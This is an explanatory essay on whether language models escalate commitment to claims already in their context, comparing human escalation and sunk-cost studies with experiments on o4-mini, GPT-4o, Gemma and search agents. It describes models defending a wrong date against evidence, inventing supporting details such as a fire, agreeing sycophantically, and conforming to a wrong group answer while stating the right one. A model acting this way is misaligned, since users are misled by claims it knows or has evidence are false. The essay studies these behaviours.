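# Do language models escalate commitment to claims and stories already in their context?

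## The question, and what research on people says about escalation

Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to stick with a choice, or invest more in it, after evidence turns against it, because they made the choice themselves. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about money, such as when a manager puts more money into a project they backed after it does badly. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes do something that looks similar. Once a conversation contains a false claim, the model may stick to it and build on it in later replies. Experiments can help determine whether this is escalation in the psychologists' sense or something simpler that looks the same.

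In an invented example, a woman writing a leaflet about her town asks a model when the local lighthouse went into service. The model answers 1871. She pastes in a page from the harbour authority's log, which gives 1884. The model replies that 1871 is correct and that the log must refer to the relighting after a fire, though nothing earlier in the conversation mentioned a fire. Two messages later she asks for a paragraph of history, and the model writes that the lighthouse went into service in 1871 and that a keeper died in the great fire of 1883.

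To see how this can happen, one has to know what the model works from. One message in a conversation, the user's or the model's, is a *turn*. The *context* is all the text the model reads before it produces its next words: the woman's questions, the log page, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and the model's own earlier replies. The model produces its answer one word at a time (strictly one token, a word or a piece of one), and each word depends on everything before it. If c is the context and the reply consists of the words x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the reply is

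P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Each word the model produces therefore affects every later word, and when the reply ends, all of it is added to c for the next turn. From then on, "1871" is an input, just like the log page. The model's weights, the numerical settings fixed in training, don't change during the conversation, and the transcript ordinarily holds the only trace of the model having given a date. Markers in the text show where each speaker's turn begins, so the same sentence can reach the model labelled as its own or as someone else's.

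The model still affirms the date after the log page. This is *persistence*, which means continuing to affirm an earlier claim after evidence or a retraction that should have removed it. The fire and the dead keeper are *amplification*, because the model has extended the claim with content that nothing supports. Restating the date with growing certainty would also count. An *ownership effect* is the extra weight a model gives a claim because it appears as the model's own, compared with the same claim from someone else. Nobody can tell whether this effect is present just by reading the exchange. Testing for it would require running the conversation again with 1871 in another source, such as a letter from a local historian, and seeing whether the model kept to the date as often.

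None of these amounts to escalation by itself. A model that learned a wrong date in training will repeat 1871 whatever came before in the context, so it persists without being committed to an earlier choice. A model that adds detail to every date in its context, the historian's as readily as its own, amplifies, but not because of a choice it made earlier. And a model might slightly favour its own claims when the evidence is balanced, yet drop them when it sees the first good document against them. The human case is distinctive because it combines all three. People stay with a choice and put more into it because the choice was theirs.

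These distinctions can be measured. Let *own* be the share of conversations in which the model still gives 1871 after reading the log, when the date first appeared in the model's own turn. Let *other* be the share when the date came from the historian, and *clean* the share in a *clean context*, where the model gets the question and the log page with no earlier conversation. The ownership effect is own − other. If own and other both exceed clean, the date's presence in the conversation is affecting the answer, which is *narrative lock-in*. *In-context updating*, changing an answer in response to information in the context, is right when that information is evidence such as the harbour log, but wrong when it is only a user's annoyance.

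### Staw's investment experiment

Barry Staw ran the founding experiment on people and published it in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. His participants were 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, who each made financial decisions for a hypothetical company with two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products. An initial $10 million went to one division. The participants then saw figures for the next five years and split a further $20 million between the two divisions as they liked. Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first sum.

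He manipulated two factors, which he crossed to give four groups. The first was responsibility. Participants either made the first decision themselves (high responsibility) or read that another financial officer had made it (low responsibility). Staw also had participants write their names on each page of the case materials to strengthen the sense of responsibility. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) had to replace this step when they gave the task to a language model in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. The second factor was the outcome. Some participants saw figures in which the chosen division had returned to profit while its rival kept declining, and others saw the reverse.

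Students who had made the original decision themselves put more money into the original division than those who had inherited the decision (F(1,235) = 14.40; the F ratio compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, and a value near 1 means no effect). Students also invested more in it after bad results than after good ones (F = 17.93). The two factors interacted (F = 5.56), and students whose own choice had failed invested the most. This last result made Staw's paper famous, since one would expect people to invest less after bad news.

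Fifty years on, that result looks a good deal less secure. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 American-platform workers, registering their plan in advance and keeping Staw's materials almost unchanged. Their four group means, in millions of dollars out of the 20 available, were these:

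| What happened to the first division | Participant chose it | Another officer chose it |
|---|---|---|
| It recovered | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| It declined further | 8.41 | 6.99 |

Responsibility again had an effect, about as large as in 1976 (F(1,396) = 16.39). The outcome also had an effect, but in the opposite direction from 1976, with people giving more to a division that was doing well. The interaction between responsibility and outcome was no longer significant (F = 1.20, p = .273). Even participants who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half of the new money.

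Any money that participants did not give to one division went to the other. Participants who had made the first choice themselves gave the healthier division about the same amount on average, whether or not they had backed it at the start. It got 11.49 million from those who had backed it and 11.59 million from those who had backed the declining division, which got the remaining 8.41 million. Participants who inherited the decision gave the healthier division 9.02 million if the previous officer had backed it and 13.01 million if he had passed it over. Taken at face value, the responsibility effect in this replication came from people turning away from a stranger's choice, and hardly at all from people sticking with their own.

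If a test shows that a model favors its own claims over others', the model may be overrating its own or underrating the others. Only a comparison with a clean context can distinguish the two. Staw's design has no such comparison group, because every participant either makes a decision or inherits one.

Other attempts to replicate Staw's result have been less successful. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Dhanda and colleagues suggest that the Polish translation of the materials may have contributed. The open-science group FORRT lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022 under *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in its atlas of replications. Earlier, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reported that,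 in a sample of 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad outcomes both contributed to escalation but neither was necessary for it. Because the evidence on people is unsettled, a model that fails to reproduce Staw's pattern may not differ much from them.

### Why people persist

Staw thought people put more money into a failing choice to justify themselves, because withdrawing would mean admitting, to themselves or others, that they had chosen badly. The idea comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), which holds that people are uncomfortable when their ideas conflict and change whichever idea is easiest to change. Festinger and James Carlsmith tested the theory in 1959 on male students at Stanford, who spent a long session on a deliberately tedious manual task and then agreed to tell the next participant that it had been enjoyable. Some received $1 for this and others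 $20. Afterwards, those who had received $1 rated the task as more enjoyable than those who had received $20. Twenty dollars was enough to justify a small lie but one dollar was not, so the students who received $1 came to believe something closer to what they had said. This may be the human finding closest to the lighthouse example, because the students had committed themselves to a false statement rather than an investment.

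Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, argue that people's decisions are influenced by money, time or effort they have already spent and cannot get back. It should have no influence, since it is the same whatever they do next. At a university theatre, they randomly assigned people buying season tickets to pay the full $15, $2 less, or $7 less. Over the first half of the season, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. In the second half, the groups no longer differed reliably. Arkes and Blumer think people dislike appearing wasteful and use the tickets to avoid having wasted the money. They doubt that dissonance explains much about failing investments, because dissonance theory predicts that investors will grow fond of their bad projects, and bad projects mostly cause distress.

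Their questionnaire studies are more useful here because they come close to separating the three elements. In one, participants imagined being the president of an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the work was 90% done, a competitor brought out a better plane. Of 48 participants, 41 voted to spend the remaining $1 million. Only 10 of 60 were in favour when the same amount would have started the project from nothing. Arkes and Blumer then asked other participants to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among those who had already put money into the project and 34% among those who had not. This is the paper's closest result to amplification, because the earlier commitment goes along with a more optimistic view of the facts. Arkes and Blumer could not determine whether the optimism caused the spending or resulted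 from it.

Arkes and Blumer also retold the story in the third person, about a company called Acme, so that the participant had no part in it. Support for finishing the plane fell from 41 of 48 people (about 85%) to 37 of 58 (64%). Some of the effect therefore depended on the participant being in charge, but most of it remained when they weren't. A similar experiment about ski trips found no difference between people who had paid for the trip and people who had won it as a prize, and Arkes and Blumer called their evidence that personal involvement matters equivocal.

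The sunk cost effect occurs with real effort as well as imagined money. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work for a lottery ticket and then offered to exchange it for one that was better in every respect, but 23% kept the ticket they had worked for. People's tendency to overvalue what they already own accounted for only about a third of this.

Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, offers an explanation that doesn't involve pride. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further loss hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer present an argument by the economist Richard Thaler about a football game in a blizzard. Suppose losing x dollars causes a pain of √x, sitting through the storm is as bad as losing 16 dollars, and the game brings a pleasure of 4. Someone with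 a free ticket is indifferent between going and staying home, because the pain of the storm is √16 = 4. Someone who paid 9 dollars for a ticket feels a pain of √9 = 3 if they stay home. If they go, they get the pleasure of 4 and a combined pain of √(16 + 9) = 5, a net loss of only 1. The storm hurts less when it comes on top of an earlier loss, so the person who paid goes to the game.

In 1986 the management scholar Glen Whyte applied this to escalation. After bad news, people see a choice between stopping, which means a sure loss, and continuing, which is a gamble that might recover everything. People who face losses tend to gamble, so this explanation does not require self-justification. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023) provides evidence that framing has this effect with real money at stake. In a simplified poker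 game, players paid for cards one at a time, at a rising price, and could drop out at any point and keep their remaining points. They kept paying more often when the game described outcomes as losses than when it described them as gains.

The same experiments also address a harder objection to Staw. People usually prefer an option they chose themselves, but may not prefer one they inherited, so comparing the two groups mixes up the effects of responsibility and preference. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey made this argument in 2009, and in their data initial preference accounted for the whole responsibility effect. Doerflinger and colleagues tested this by having the computer make the early bets in half of the rounds and, in two of their three experiments, recording whether players preferred the initial investment. Preference increased reinvestment, but players were still more likely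 to carry on after their own decisions than after the computer's, so preference did not explain the whole effect of responsibility.

Persisting may also often be sensible. Northcraft and Wolf argued in 1984 that many laboratory demonstrations of "entrapment" show nothing irrational. A person who has waited twenty minutes for a bus has some reason to wait longer, because the bus is now more likely to come soon. Similarly, someone who studied a company's history and chose the consumer division had reasons that may still hold after a few bad years. Doerflinger and colleagues found that responsibility for earlier bets, or a preference for them, made poker players stay too long with bad cards but also kept them in the game with good ones. Players without that responsibility, or without that preference, tended to abandon hands that were worth playing.

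Reviewers of this literature have not settled on one explanation. Joel Brockner's 1992 review considered self-justification alongside the expectancy view, in which people weigh the chance that more resources will reach the goal against the cost. It treated prospect theory as a rival that can explain escalation without self-justification. Brockner discussed a study by Davis and Bobko (1986) that found no effect of personal responsibility when the results were framed positively. In 2012, Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the experiments. Sunk costs, time already invested, responsibility for the first decision, threats to the ego and closeness to completion were all associated with more escalation. Information about other uses for the money and anticipated regret were associated with less. Preference for the initial choice had a small positive effect, which they judged too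 small to explain away the effect of responsibility.

In some escalation experiments, participants make the first decision themselves, while in others the experimenter assigns it to them and tells them it is theirs. Sleesman and colleagues found no difference in escalation between the two kinds of study. They took this as evidence against the preference account, since people who make the choice themselves should have stronger preferences. Doerflinger and colleagues reply that the result is just as much a problem for the responsibility account, since those people should also feel more responsible.

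### What could produce the same behaviour in a language model

Several of these explanations require conditions that a model answering a question about a lighthouse does not obviously meet. Self-justification requires a self-image that admitting an error would damage. The sunk-cost account requires a prior investment. Arkes and Blumer distinguish their effect from sales techniques in which the customer has made only a verbal commitment, because no funds are at risk there. A model's earlier claim is also only a verbal commitment. The explanation from prospect theory requires outcomes that count as losses for the decision-maker, and a model loses nothing during the conversation by giving a wrong date. A model trained on human writing may still reproduce the words of a proud or thrifty person, but the explanation would then be imitation of the people who wrote the text, not pride or thrift in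 the model.

The less emotional explanations apply better to language models. Preference has an almost exact counterpart. A model that said 1871 once would quite likely say it again if asked afresh, since the same weights produce both answers. Schulz-Hardt's objection therefore applies here too, and the clean context addresses it. Rational persistence also applies, because an earlier answer may reflect knowledge that a single pasted document should not automatically outweigh. So does Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception, which holds that people infer their own opinions by observing what they have done. Psychologists use it to explain why people who grant a small favour later grant a larger one. A system that reads its own earlier replies as part of its input could make a similar inference, even without an ego to protect.

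Experiments on models can also assign decisions, much as the human studies did. An experimenter can let a model generate a claim, write the claim and place it in the model's turn, or tell the model in the question that it decided something earlier. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses the last method. Its prompts attribute a past decision either to the model or to an independent actor, add evidence that the decision was a mistake, and ask how strongly the model intends to change it. The difference between the two versions estimates an ownership effect. But a model that reads "you decided this" has less information than one whose context contains the decision and its own reasons for it, so a null result in the first case does not rule out an effect in the second.

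For persistence in models, then, there are five candidate explanations.

Language models continue text by imitating the patterns in their context. If a speaker in a transcript has asserted a date and then defended it, that speaker will probably defend it again in the model's continuation.

*Treating an earlier answer as evidence.* In most documents, an earlier statement is a fair guide to what is true, or at least to what the rest of the document will assume. A model that has learned this will give "1871" some weight against the log page. The right amount of weight depends on how reliable the earlier answer is, and is sometimes more than zero.

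*Continuing a story or a role.* Once a history of the lighthouse includes a fire, the rest of it has to deal with the fire, and a keeper is the obvious person to be inside. The same applies to roles. When Barkett and colleagues cast a model as an executive whose career was tied to a failing division, the model gave that division most of the money.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its replies. If raters mark down replies that contradict earlier ones, this training may teach the model to agree with its earlier replies even when they were wrong.

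*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user beyond what the evidence supports. A sycophantic model sticks to an earlier claim because the user likes it, not because the claim is already in the context.

These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the conversation. The predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms, and more than one mechanism may affect the same reply.

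| Explanation | The same claim in someone else's turn | What should weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of patterns | Weaker, if the pattern lies in the model's own replies; about as strong, if repetition alone matters | Fewer repetitions, or deletion of the earlier replies |
| Earlier answer as evidence | Depends on how reliable each speaker appears | A note that the answer was a random guess |
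| Story or role | About as strong, as long as the story continues | A plain factual question outside the story |
| Trained consistency | Much weaker | Moving the claim out of the model's turn |
| Sycophancy | Depends on what the user wants | A user who wants the claim gone |

Only trained consistency would produce an ownership effect almost by definition, and even that would be a habit of agreeing with text under one label in the transcript, which falls short of a person's reluctance to admit a mistake. Sycophancy is the easiest to confuse with the other explanations, because in many real conversations the user likes the claim the model keeps. The lighthouse conversation is an exception because the woman had the log in her hand and wanted the date corrected, so a sycophantic model would have given her 1884.

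## Classic commitment experiments given to language models

### The investment task

Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's investment task to o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. They ran four versions of the task, totaling 6,500 trials. The version closest to the original had 2,000 trials. In half of these, the model played a financial executive who made both the first $10 million decision and the later $20 million one. In the other half, it played a newly hired executive who inherited the first decision.

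When the first division had declined, o4-mini gave it less money if the model had chosen that division itself (an average of $4.65 million) than if it had inherited the choice from a predecessor ($5.18 million). People gave more after their own choice, both in Staw's experiment and in its 2025 replication. When the division had recovered, the model gave it $14.41 million after its own choice and $14.19 million after the predecessor's, a difference small enough to be chance. Whether the division had recovered accounted for about 89% of the variation in the model's allocations, and who had made the first choice accounted for well under 1%.

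The ownership effect after a failure was slightly negative, about half a million dollars out of 20 million. That figure is hard to interpret because the two sets of trials differed in more than who had made the first choice. In the own-choice trials, Barkett and colleagues replaced Staw's signatures on the case materials with a warning that senior management was watching the model's performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. The newly hired executive got no such warning, and the warning alone could move half a million dollars away from a failing division. The model also picked the first division itself in the own-choice trials, while in the others it was picked at random. If o4-mini nearly always prefers the same division at the start, the comparison partly measures a difference between the divisions.

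The lack of escalation is much clearer than the small reversal. In 500 trials where the division it had chosen was failing, o4-mini never gave that division more than $8 million of the $20 million.

In the advisory version, a vice-president of the company had placed the first $10 million alone and now asked the model for advice. The vice-president proposed either to put the new money into the same division or to move it to the other one. Barkett and colleagues report how often the model gave its support:

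| Results of the first division | Vice-president wants to reinvest in it | Vice-president wants to move the money |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Bad | 0% | 12.6% |

The model never supported putting more money into a failing division, but it also rejected most proposals to move money out of one. It supported most proposals to move money out of a successful division. This contradicts its behaviour in the first version of the task, where it put more than 70% of the new money into a division that had recovered. Barkett and colleagues don't explain the pattern, and they describe the model's behaviour in this study as rational.

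It is unclear what the percentages count. Barkett and colleagues label them as support for escalation and combine them to conclude that the model supported escalation in 26% of cases, or 520 out of 2,000. But 492 of those cases come from trials in which the vice-president wanted to move the money, and supporting that plan is the opposite of escalation. The figures may instead show how often the model recommended the original division, whatever the vice-president wanted. The model would then have backed a successful division 85.8% of the time when the vice-president wanted to leave and 5.6% of the time when the vice-president wanted to stay, which is just as hard to believe. Swapping the labels for good and bad results would make sense of three of the four cells, but it would also mean that the model rejected all 500 proposals to reinvest in a successful division, and nothing in the paper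 suggests that the labels were swapped.

The advisory study supports no conclusion about escalation until someone rechecks the data. Even if the data are sound, the study could not have shown an ownership effect, because Barkett and colleagues told the model that it had played no part in the first decision.

Two copies of the model then exchanged three rounds of messages about the investment before the decision, in 500 trials where the division they were responsible for had failed. When the two were peers deciding jointly, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%). When one was a vice-president with sole authority and the other an assistant who could only advise, the escalation rate was 46.2% (115 of 249 trials).

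Both rates are far higher than in the first version of the task, where o4-mini working alone never escalated in 500 trials, if escalation means giving the failing division more than half of the money. But Barkett and colleagues do not say what allocation counted as escalation here, and one column of their results must be wrong. It should give the average share that went to Consumer Products under each arrangement, but it repeats the escalation rates, 0.462 and 0.992, which can't average out to the 0.487 that the paper reports for all trials together.

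If the 99.2% is right, something about the discussion probably caused it. Over three rounds, the context fills up with arguments for whichever proposal came first, and each agent reads the other's agreement along with its own earlier messages. The agents could stick with the first proposal because they imitate that pattern, or because each defers to the other. An experimenter could test whether the first proposal matters by writing it for them, in favour of the failing division in half of the trials and against it in the rest.

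### An executive with a stake in the failing division

The fourth version produced the paper's other high figure. Barkett and colleagues had o4-mini play a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while its rival was gaining. The character had stock options that depended on the failing division, a job and reputation at risk, a divorce under way, and a child's college tuition to pay. The model split $50 million between the two divisions, giving the failing one an average of 68.95% over 2,000 trials and at least 60% in 97.45% of them.

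Barkett and colleagues interpret this as escalation that appears once a model's assumed identity is tied to a decision. But the model had made no earlier choice. The prompt described a character who had, and asked the model to decide as a leader facing sunk costs and thinking of their legacy. A novelist given the same prompt would probably also have the vice-president back the old division. The character may even be acting rationally, since stock options tied to a division are a selfish reason to fund it.

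The result therefore fits the story-or-role explanation at least as well as it fits commitment. Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an even split, and ran no trials in which the same executive had no stake or had championed the healthier division. They also did not ask the model, outside the role, which split would earn the company the most. If the model named the healthier division when asked plainly but funded the failing one in character, that would be strong evidence of role-playing. Even then, a company that gives its AI system a detailed persona could get that persona's bad decisions.

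Models can reproduce the result of a famous experiment even when they appear to know the right answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran several classic studies, either telling the model which experiment it was in or presenting the same task as routine work. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear a group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and often go along with it. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B went along with the group in 83.3% of trials when Bose named the experiment, and in none when the task was presented as routine work. In some of the replies where it went along, it gave the correct length and then said it was following the group anyway.

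For sunk cost, however, Bose found no effect in gpt-oss-120B under any condition, even when the prompt named the experiment or used invented business projects unlikely to be in the training data. Adding a one-sentence agreeable or sceptical personality did not produce the effect either. So knowing how people are supposed to behave was not enough to make this model keep investing in a failing project. Bose ran the sunk-cost test on this one model only, and did not give it troubles like the vice-president's. o4-mini may have responded to the character's stake in the division, and the word "sunk" in its instructions may have had very little effect.

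### A survey that changed who made the decision

The most direct way to test for an effect of ownership is to keep the failing decision the same and change only who made it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* did this in 2024, as one of 30 bias tests on 20 models. The paper's dataset has 30,000 test cases set in 200 invented management situations, and GPT-4o filled in the details of each. Each model answered the two versions of a case in separate conversations, so neither answer could influence the other.

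Every test in the survey used the same scoring rule. If a₁ and a₂ are the model's two answers, y₁ and y₂ are reference values and k is a constant that depends on the test, the score is

m = k · (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|).

Scores range from −1 to 1, and zero means that the two answers are equally far from their reference values. Dividing by the larger distance puts very different tests on one scale, but it also makes the score depend on where the answers fall. With k = 1 and both reference values at zero, answers of 2 and 1 on a seven-point scale give a score of 0.5, while answers of 7 and 6 give 0.14, although both pairs differ by one point. A model that rarely wants to change any decision could therefore get a much higher ownership score than one that usually does, even if both show the same difference between their own decisions and other people's.

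The survey reports evidence of all 30 biases, including escalation of commitment, in at least some of the 20 models. That is an easy standard to meet with so many models, and all of them are now old.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) used an essay arguing for an opinion, which a model can produce, whereas the investment experiments concern money that a model doesn't have. The study adapts a standard test of cognitive dissonance, in which people argue for a view they don't hold and then report what they think.

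The researchers asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, to write an essay of about 600 words on whether Vladimir Putin is a good or a bad leader. They told it that it could choose either side, but that they had enough essays on one side and needed more on the other. In control conversations, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution, the bell curve of statistics. The researchers then said they were moving on to an unrelated task and asked GPT-4o to rate Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision on seven-point scales. They told it not to base its answers on the essay and to give its "true perceptions". They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no rating could influence another.

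In 150 conversations, the ratings shifted in the direction of the essay. In units of the standard deviation of all the ratings, they averaged 1.04 with a favourable essay, −1.03 with a hostile one, and almost exactly zero in the control conversations. Lehr and colleagues point out that these differences, at around two within-group standard deviations, are far larger than those in experiments on people. Part of the reason may be that fifty runs of one model vary less than fifty people do, which makes any shift look large by this measure.

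An essay in the context could pull the ratings toward it without any commitment on the model's part. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect, and argued that it should not depend on whether the model had a choice. They therefore ran 900 more conversations. In half of them the model could choose as before, and in the other half they ordered it to take one side ("I insist you write a positive essay about Putin"). These are the shifts away from the control essay, in standard deviations of all the ratings:

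| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Lehr and colleagues had predicted that choice would make no difference, but it increased the shift in both directions. They concluded that GPT-4o shows a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, but said this does not imply consciousness. To check whether the model had written better essays when it had a choice, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the result.

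The table also shows that about three quarters of the shift appeared when GPT-4o had no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that a context window effect may explain that part, and they base their argument for something like selfhood on the remaining quarter.

That quarter has a simpler explanation. Someone guessing an author's real opinion from an essay will give the essay more weight if the author chose the side than if somebody ordered it. A model that predicts what the speaker in a transcript would say next could make the same inference, with no self to protect. This would be Bem's self-perception applied to a transcript, and it would make the choice effect a case of treating an earlier answer as evidence. The two requests also differed in tone, since only one used "must" and "insist". An experimenter could reduce these doubts by keeping one finished essay and changing only the request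 above it. Any difference in the ratings would then come from how the request presents the essay. The experimenter could also retell the exchange as a story about some other writer and ask the model what that writer thinks of Putin, to see whether it applies the same reasoning to anyone.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether the effect depended on who wrote the essay. They repeated the 150-conversation experiment three times, with the model writing the essay in some conversations and the user's message supplying it in others. They used the ChatGPT website first, then OpenAI's API, and finally pasted the whole exchange into a single message that labelled the essay as the model's or the user's. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay in every condition. The researchers concluded that the model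 was responding to its context in general, and that the chat format misleads people into thinking it treats its own text differently.

The experiments by Cummins and colleagues show that an essay can shift the model's ratings even when the model didn't write it. This is narrative lock-in, and it undercuts any reading of the basic shift as self-justification. But the shift could still be larger when the model wrote the essay, which would be an ownership effect. A user who supplies a glowing essay about Putin may also seem to admire him, so sycophancy could have added to the shift in those conversations and hidden an ownership effect. Cummins and colleagues also didn't repeat the comparison between giving the model a choice and ordering it to write, which was the main evidence for selfhood. They object to that comparison because small, arbitrary changes to a prompt are known to change a model's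 output a great deal.

In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they never claimed more than mimicry of human dissonance. They also present new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence.

The human result that GPT-4o was supposed to resemble is in doubt. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* reports a similar essay experiment on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories, which did not support its main hypothesis. The Association for Psychological Science reported that students who could choose whether to write the essay were no more likely to change their attitude than students who had to write it. If that result holds, GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice seems to reflect how psychologists have long written about people more than how people behave.

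### Tests on newer models

Later experiments have mostly used new tasks instead of repeating the investment decision or the Putin essay. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models played a game in which people are known to stick with a goal too long. The player chooses one kind of animal, crabs, octopuses or fish, to fill an empty net. Each round then offers different amounts of each animal, so the first goal can stop being the best one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted with their goals about as much as people do, while other models' persistence ranged from extremely low to extremely high.

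Unlike the vice-president in the investment task, these models made the first choice themselves and could abandon it at any point. Gemini and Qwen's behaviour is therefore closer to human escalation than anything o4-mini did alone. But the game has no version in which the player inherits someone else's half-filled net, so it can't show whether the models persisted because they had chosen the goal themselves. A preference for one animal, or a habit of repeating the last move, would produce the same behaviour.

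*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) attributed a position on a moral dilemma to the model itself, the user or another AI. None of the eight models committed to the user's position at a higher rate than to its own. This is evidence against sycophancy as the reason models stick to a position, at least on moral questions. It doesn't show that models favor their own positions, because a model that treated both sources alike would give the same result.

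The most recent and best-controlled test uses search agents, which are models that look things up over many steps. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents and gave each agent a question and 12 uses of its search and reading tools. Before the agent started, they filled its history with ten steps of work on a dead-end line of search. As a control, they used a neutral history of the same length and structure, which shows whether a long context alone slows an agent down. They then counted how often the agent switched to a productive line of search.

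After a neutral history, eight of the nine models that took this test switched every time. The dead-end history lowered the switching rate by 15 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell by 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model, and did not fall at all for MiniMax M2.5. Past failure therefore made most of these agents somewhat more likely to keep failing, though the strongest still got out of the dead end in the great majority of trials.

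Xiao and Yu also described identical work as either the agent's own or someone else's, and detected no difference in switching. The two rates were within three points of each other for most models. The largest gap was 8 points, for Qwen3-Next, but that model switched less often when the failed work was described as someone else's, which is the opposite of an ownership effect. This suggests that the dead end holds agents back because it is in the context, regardless of whose work it is said to be. The test is limited as evidence about commitment, however, because Xiao and Yu supplied the dead-end steps themselves, so no agent had to decide whether to give up a search it had actually begun.

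## Showing or hiding a model's own first answer

A better test of commitment than Xiao and Yu's lets the model make the first choice itself, then compares its behaviour with and without a record of that choice. Experimenters can't run this test on people, who remember what they just said, but a language model has only the transcript, which experimenters can edit.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared showing a model its own first answer with hiding it, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and they mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open-weight model.

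### The two-turn experiment

Each trial began with a question about a city's latitude and two possible answers, such as (a) 16.8 or (b) 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% above or below the right one, which made the task hard enough that Gemma got about three quarters of the questions right. Gemma replied with only a letter.

Kumaran and colleagues also measured the model's confidence, using the probabilities it gave to "a" and "b" just before it produced the letter. Such probabilities are often too extreme, so the researchers used 40,000 other questions to rescale them to match the model's actual accuracy as closely as possible. They never included the confidence figures in the conversation.

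In the second message, the user passed on advice from another language model, which the researchers had invented, and stated that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% (no better than a coin toss) to 100% in steps of ten points. The advice either agreed with Gemma's first answer or opposed it, or the researchers blanked it out as "xx". The user then told Gemma that it could change its answer and asked for a final one. In half of the conditions, the transcript still showed Gemma's first answer. In the other half, the researchers replaced the answer's letter with "xx" and told Gemma that they had done so. Gemma answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations.

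The model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Under opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%.

Gemma never changed its first answer when that answer was visible and nothing opposed it. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, the averages imply that Gemma changed it in roughly 12% of trials. Those changes are mostly noise, since the model picks its words partly at random and small differences in a prompt can tip a close decision. Part of the effect of showing the answer is therefore harmless, because it prevents random changes when the model has learned nothing new. But noise of that size can't explain the 46-point gap under opposing advice.

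The visible answer also raised the model's confidence. When the advice was blank, final confidence was almost exactly where it should have been if the answer was hidden, but 21 points too high on average if it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*, a term from research on people, who tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. It is a mild form of amplification, because the model becomes more confident in its claim without any new support. The change is only in the model's probabilities, so a user would have read the same letter either way.

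Three other models showed the bias, but it protected their answers from opposing advice to very different degrees. These are the shares of trials in which each changed its answer after such advice:

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o behaved differently from the other models. Without advice, it changed its answer in 35.2% of trials when the answer was hidden, but in only 0.7% when it was visible. Once the adviser disagreed, it gave up a visible answer almost as readily as a hidden one, which is very different from how Staw's investors behaved. A fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, changed its answer more often after agreement than after disagreement, so Kumaran and colleagues did not analyse it further.

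### How far should the advice have moved the model?

Keeping an answer against advice is a mistake only if the advice was good enough to overturn it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, says how good that is. Let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and q the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees. The confidence that should remain is

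p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

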